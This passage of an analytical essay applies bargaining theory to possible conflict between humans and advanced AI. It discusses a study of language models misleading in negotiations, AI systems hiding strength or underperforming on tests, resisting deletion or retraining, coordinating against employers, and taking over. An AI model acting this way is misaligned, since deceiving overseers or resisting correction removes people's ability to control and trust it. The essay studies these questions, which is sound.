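These gaps can cause a war even if everyone knows exactly what the AI system can do. Suppose the AI would win 70 per cent of the time against poor human defences and 10 per cent of the time against good ones, and each side would lose 0.1 of the value at stake by fighting. Fighting is then worth 0.6 to the AI if the defences are poor and nothing if they are good. Humans with good defences therefore have reason to offer it almost nothing.

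But humans with poor defences would like to make the same offer, because if the AI accepted it, they would keep nearly the whole prize instead of 0.4. To deter this bluff, the AI would have to refuse the low offer at least three quarters of the time. When human defences really were good, this policy would usually lead to a war that the AI would very likely lose.

Humans could avoid this by proving that their defences are good, but the proof might show the AI how to get around them. If the AI refuses the low offer exactly three quarters of the time, humans with good defences can expect 0.85 when they reveal nothing. If the proof raises the AI's chance of winning by D, the humans must offer it D and keep 1 − D, so disclosure is worthwhile only if D is below 0.15.

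AI systems may offer a way to reduce D, because humans can copy them. Clifton suggests in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that advanced AI systems could let copies of themselves inspect one another and send back only what the two sides need to reach a bargain. Humans could similarly let a copy of the AI study their defences on an isolated computer and report whether the defences are good, and then delete the copy.

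The original system would still need a reason to believe the report. Humans would control everything the copy saw, so they could show it defences that didn't exist. A cryptographic proof could establish that the right model wrote the report, but not that the defences it examined were real. If the isolation failed, humans would have revealed their defences to a potential enemy.

Intentions are even harder to prove. Talk alone is usually not credible, but Fearon makes an exception for a side that expects many similar disputes and so has a reputation to protect. This exception may help here, because humans will deal with many generations of AI systems, and later ones may learn how people treated earlier ones.

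Current testing makes such a reputation harder to build. Testers often put models in invented situations to see how they behave, and models often consider whether they are being tested. An AI system might therefore reasonably suspect that a sincere offer of a deal was another test. Developers could promise never to use a certain channel for invented scenarios, but they would have to give up some useful tests and find a way for a model to recognise the channel.

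### Would an AI system be honest about its strength?

An AI system would have the same reasons as a state to seem strong in a negotiation or to hide its strength before a conflict. It would have another reason to seem weak if it expected humans to retrain or restrict it as soon as it looked dangerous.

The system may not know how strong it is, just as Claude wrongly judged that it couldn't improve the attack on a widely used encryption standard. A model's honest answer about its abilities may therefore be wrong, and its developer may know much more about them from test results than the model does.

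This gives humans private information about both sides and a reason to disclose it selectively. In the original example, an AI system that is equally likely to be strong or weak, and doesn't know which, would accept 0.4. If a test shows that it is strong, humans can keep 0.2 more by not telling it, since it would demand 0.6 if it knew. If the test shows that it is weak, they can keep 0.2 more by telling it. But an AI system that understood this would take silence as a sign that it is strong and ask for more.

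Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, tested how language models behave when they have something to hide. They had five models haggle over cheap goods such as rice and soap, with each model playing both buyer and seller. The buyer's highest acceptable price was always above the seller's lowest, so both could gain from a deal. In each of six rounds, the two sides exchanged messages and made offers. In some trials, only one side knew the other's price limit.

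Another language model, which could see both limits, rated honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful even against one's own interest). When only one side knew both limits, that side's average score was between 1.0 and 1.3 for every model, where 1 meant misleading but technically true. For example, one seller that could have accepted $1.29 for a bag of rice presented $1.95 as a fair price.

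Being misleading brought no advantage. In all five models, the side that knew less got more of the gains, apparently because it opened with an ambitious demand and the better-informed side conceded. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, sellers who knew both limits got 29 per cent of the available gains. The two sides still reached a deal in at least 97 per cent of trials.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, rewarding it only for its own profit. It got better prices, but its honesty fell by 0.35 points as a buyer and by up to 0.72 as a seller. In one version, the trained seller's average price was above the buyer's limit, so the buyer would have done better to walk away. When the researchers trained a single model to play both sides, it made fewer deals than before and lost up to 14 per cent of the available gains.

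That last result comes closest to a breakdown in bargaining, but it comes from one small model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. The models were also playing roles the researchers had given them, in one-off negotiations over a few dollars. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether an AI system would lie about its own abilities, but it does suggest that training a model to succeed in negotiations won't necessarily make it honest.

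A capability test doesn't rely on what the system says about its abilities, though the system could still do badly on purpose. Testers can look for hidden abilities by training the system further, and here they don't need a foreign government's permission.

### Why advanced systems might still hide things

The conditional deals described by DiGiovanni and Clifton require the parties to prove what they know and keep their promises. Future AI systems might be much better at both than governments are. Clifton gives three reasons why advanced systems might still fail to reach such deals.

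A system might have to redesign itself to become transparent enough for others to inspect, and fall behind its rivals while it did so. The ability to start a destructive conflict might also arrive before the ability to redesign oneself or examine another mind, so early systems could be dangerous without being much better than humans at making peace. Finally, the only way to find out how a very complicated opponent would act might be to run simulations of it that take a lot of computing power.

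Clifton also warns that partial progress could make matters worse. A system whose commitments became somewhat more believable might make more threats, and have to carry some of them out. Two systems might also commit to incompatible demands before either knew what the other had done. Better disclosure doesn't fully solve this, because one of them has to commit first.

A further obstacle between humans and AI is that an AI system can let humans inspect its code, but humans have no code to show in return. They can offer laws, records and institutions instead, but these are all much easier to change later.

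A capability test could also miss spite, where a system places some value on human losses. Suppose the AI counts every unit that humans lose as half a unit gained, and war would cost each side 0.1. It would then refuse any share more than about 0.03 below p, whereas without spite it would accept a share as low as 0.1 below p. The bargaining range shrinks from 0.2 to about 0.13, although the AI's strength is the same. Clifton thinks training could produce spite if it rewards systems for beating their opponents instead of for doing well. Detecting spite would require tests of what a system tends to do.

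### Deals that both sides could rely on

Humans and AI systems might know everything about each other's strength and still fight. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives an example in which both sides know all the payoffs. In this example, "attack" means trying to disempower the other side permanently, so for humans it includes shutting an AI system down or retraining it.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
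|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans leave AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. A capability evaluation wouldn't change this, because neither side is mistaken about anything.

Salib and Goldstein trace the problem to the law, which lets an AI company own its models and delete or alter them. It has good reason to replace a model that shares 40 per cent of its goals with one that shares 80 per cent. The company gets the benefit, while everyone shares the risk that the old model fights back. Threatening to punish the old model wouldn't deter it, because it already expects an outcome as bad as any punishment.

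Giving AI systems a right not to be deleted or retrained would be a fragile way to prevent conflict. In the example, the right could make it worthwhile for an AI system to obey humans for a payoff of 1,500, leaving humans with 3,500. But if a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to keep the AI from rebelling. They would then have less than 2,999 left and would do better by leaving the AI alone, which would tempt it to attack. The right also burdens humans every day it is in force, so an AI system would have reason to doubt that the right would last.

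Salib and Goldstein prefer to give AI systems the rights companies have to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A contract not to go to war would be useless, since the winner of the war could destroy the courts. But courts could enforce an ordinary exchange, such as computing time for a new vaccine. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 exchanges each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have got from a surprise attack.

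The calculation treats a gain in the distant future as worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and reply that discounting would generally just mean more exchanges are needed. But more exchanges aren't always enough, because if each is worth δ times as much as the one before, the total can never exceed 3/(1 − δ). That limit is above 5,000 only if δ is greater than 0.9994. Sides that trade every day meet this condition if they value next year's gains at least 80 per cent as much as this year's, but sides that trade once a month would have to value them more than 99 per cent as much. Trade would therefore have to be frequent or very valuable, which it might well be with AI.

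Rights make peace possible, but mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking than by trading. Peace therefore also requires each side to believe that the other will choose it.

Information about an attack's chances of success can give an AI system more reason to trade instead. Suppose humans prove to the AI that a surprise attack would work only half the time and would leave it with nothing if it failed. An attack is then worth 2,500 on average, and the AI would gain more by trading after only 834 exchanges. Evaluations and rights could therefore support each other, although neither would be enough alone.

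Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. The people in these studies had neighbours, families and shared customs, so this is only indirect evidence about AI. Trade could also make an AI system stronger, especially if it asked for computing power in return. Salib and Goldstein answer that a system with property has something to lose, so legal penalties could start to deter it.

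### Is the AI a rival or a product?

A developer might object that it doesn't negotiate with its model, just as a carmaker doesn't negotiate with a car. It can copy, repeatedly test, change and delete the model without the model's permission. Talking about bargains and disclosure could make people forget that they have this authority, or give it up and get nothing in return.

This objection is largely right for current systems. Salib and Goldstein put today's AI in a low-power category that humans can reliably control, and think bargaining matters only for stronger systems. If humans find a dangerous ability while they have that control, they have reason to fix or restrict the model and don't need to offer it anything. But a legal right to switch a system off is useful only if the switch works. A capability evaluation can help show whether it still does, and so whether the developer is dealing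 with a product or a potential rival.

Even a developer with full control may want a model to cooperate with a test. Employers and job applicants have different interests, but applicants take interviews seriously because they want the job. Similarly, evaluation could be one of several ways to make cooperation easier, alongside promises, payments and penalties.

Suppose an AI system could gain G by cheating on a task, a check would catch it with probability t, and it would lose L if caught. It does better by being honest if tL is greater than (1 − t)G. If G is 0.3, a check that catches half of all cheating deters it only if L is more than 0.3, while a check that catches 90 per cent deters it if L is more than about 0.03. But if the system expects humans to replace it whatever it does, L is zero and no imperfect check will deter it.

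Such a check measures a system's conduct rather than its capability, and it deters only a system that knows about it. Humans also have to keep checking when everything seems to be going well, when they will be most tempted to stop to save money. A company may test its model leniently because it wants regulators to think the model is safe and customers to think it is powerful.

Another objection is that AI systems aren't a single party. Thousands of systems from rival companies may have little in common, and a deal with one wouldn't bind the rest. Salib and Goldstein reply that millions of copies of one system could act as a single party if they had the same goals and could coordinate. Goldstein describes how different systems might learn to cooperate in steps, from joint strikes against employers to shared research, a common defence force and eventually taxes.

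Neither argument shows that this will happen. But if it did, the group might be able to do things that none of its members can do alone, and testing systems one at a time could badly underestimate A's strength. Goldstein recommends keeping AI systems diverse so that they find it harder to combine. This might make a war less likely, but it would also leave humans with more parties to test and make deals with.

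### If the AI is much stronger, or soon will be

A vastly stronger AI would have little reason to bargain. If it had a 99 per cent chance of winning and expected war to reduce its payoff by only 0.1 per cent of the prize, it would leave humans no more than 1.1 per cent. A deal would still be possible in theory, but few people would find the terms acceptable. Goldstein agrees that the model isn't useful for such a case, and compares the case to humans stepping on anthills.

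Salib and Goldstein argue that this point may come later than people expect, because an AI that is better at everything can still gain from trade. Suppose that in an hour it can do 100 units of research or 10 repairs, while a person can do one unit of research or one repair. In the time a repair takes, the AI could do 10 units of research and the person could do one. Both would therefore gain if the person did a repair in exchange for more than one unit of research but less than 10.

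This argument shows that trade would be worthwhile, but not that it would pay people enough to live on. The AI might also do better by taking the land and energy that people need and using them to run more copies of itself. The argument is most convincing while the AI is still unsure whether it could take those resources by force.

Growth in AI's power is a more serious problem for any deal because humans, like a declining state, may prefer to attack early. Goldstein thinks this problem is especially likely with AI, because more data and computing power make systems stronger, new abilities can appear suddenly, and AI systems may start to improve themselves.

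Some of the most important deals would change the balance of power. Suppose humans and an AI system are equally likely to win a war, and each side's losses from fighting would equal 0.1 of the prize. The AI might agree to a reliable off-switch in return for 0.4 of the prize. Once the switch was in place, the AI's chance of winning might be only 5 per cent, and humans could take back everything they had given it. A deal that let the AI improve itself would create the same problem for humans.

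Goldstein therefore proposes limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, and on the use of AI to improve AI. Capability evaluations could help to enforce these limits by showing when a system was getting close to them. This would only require measuring whether the AI had passed a fixed level, which is much easier than agreeing with it about who would win a war. Humans would also have to be willing to stop at that level while they could still enforce it. If abilities keep doubling every few months, an AI could quickly go from being too weak for a deal to be necessary to being too strong to have a reason to accept one.
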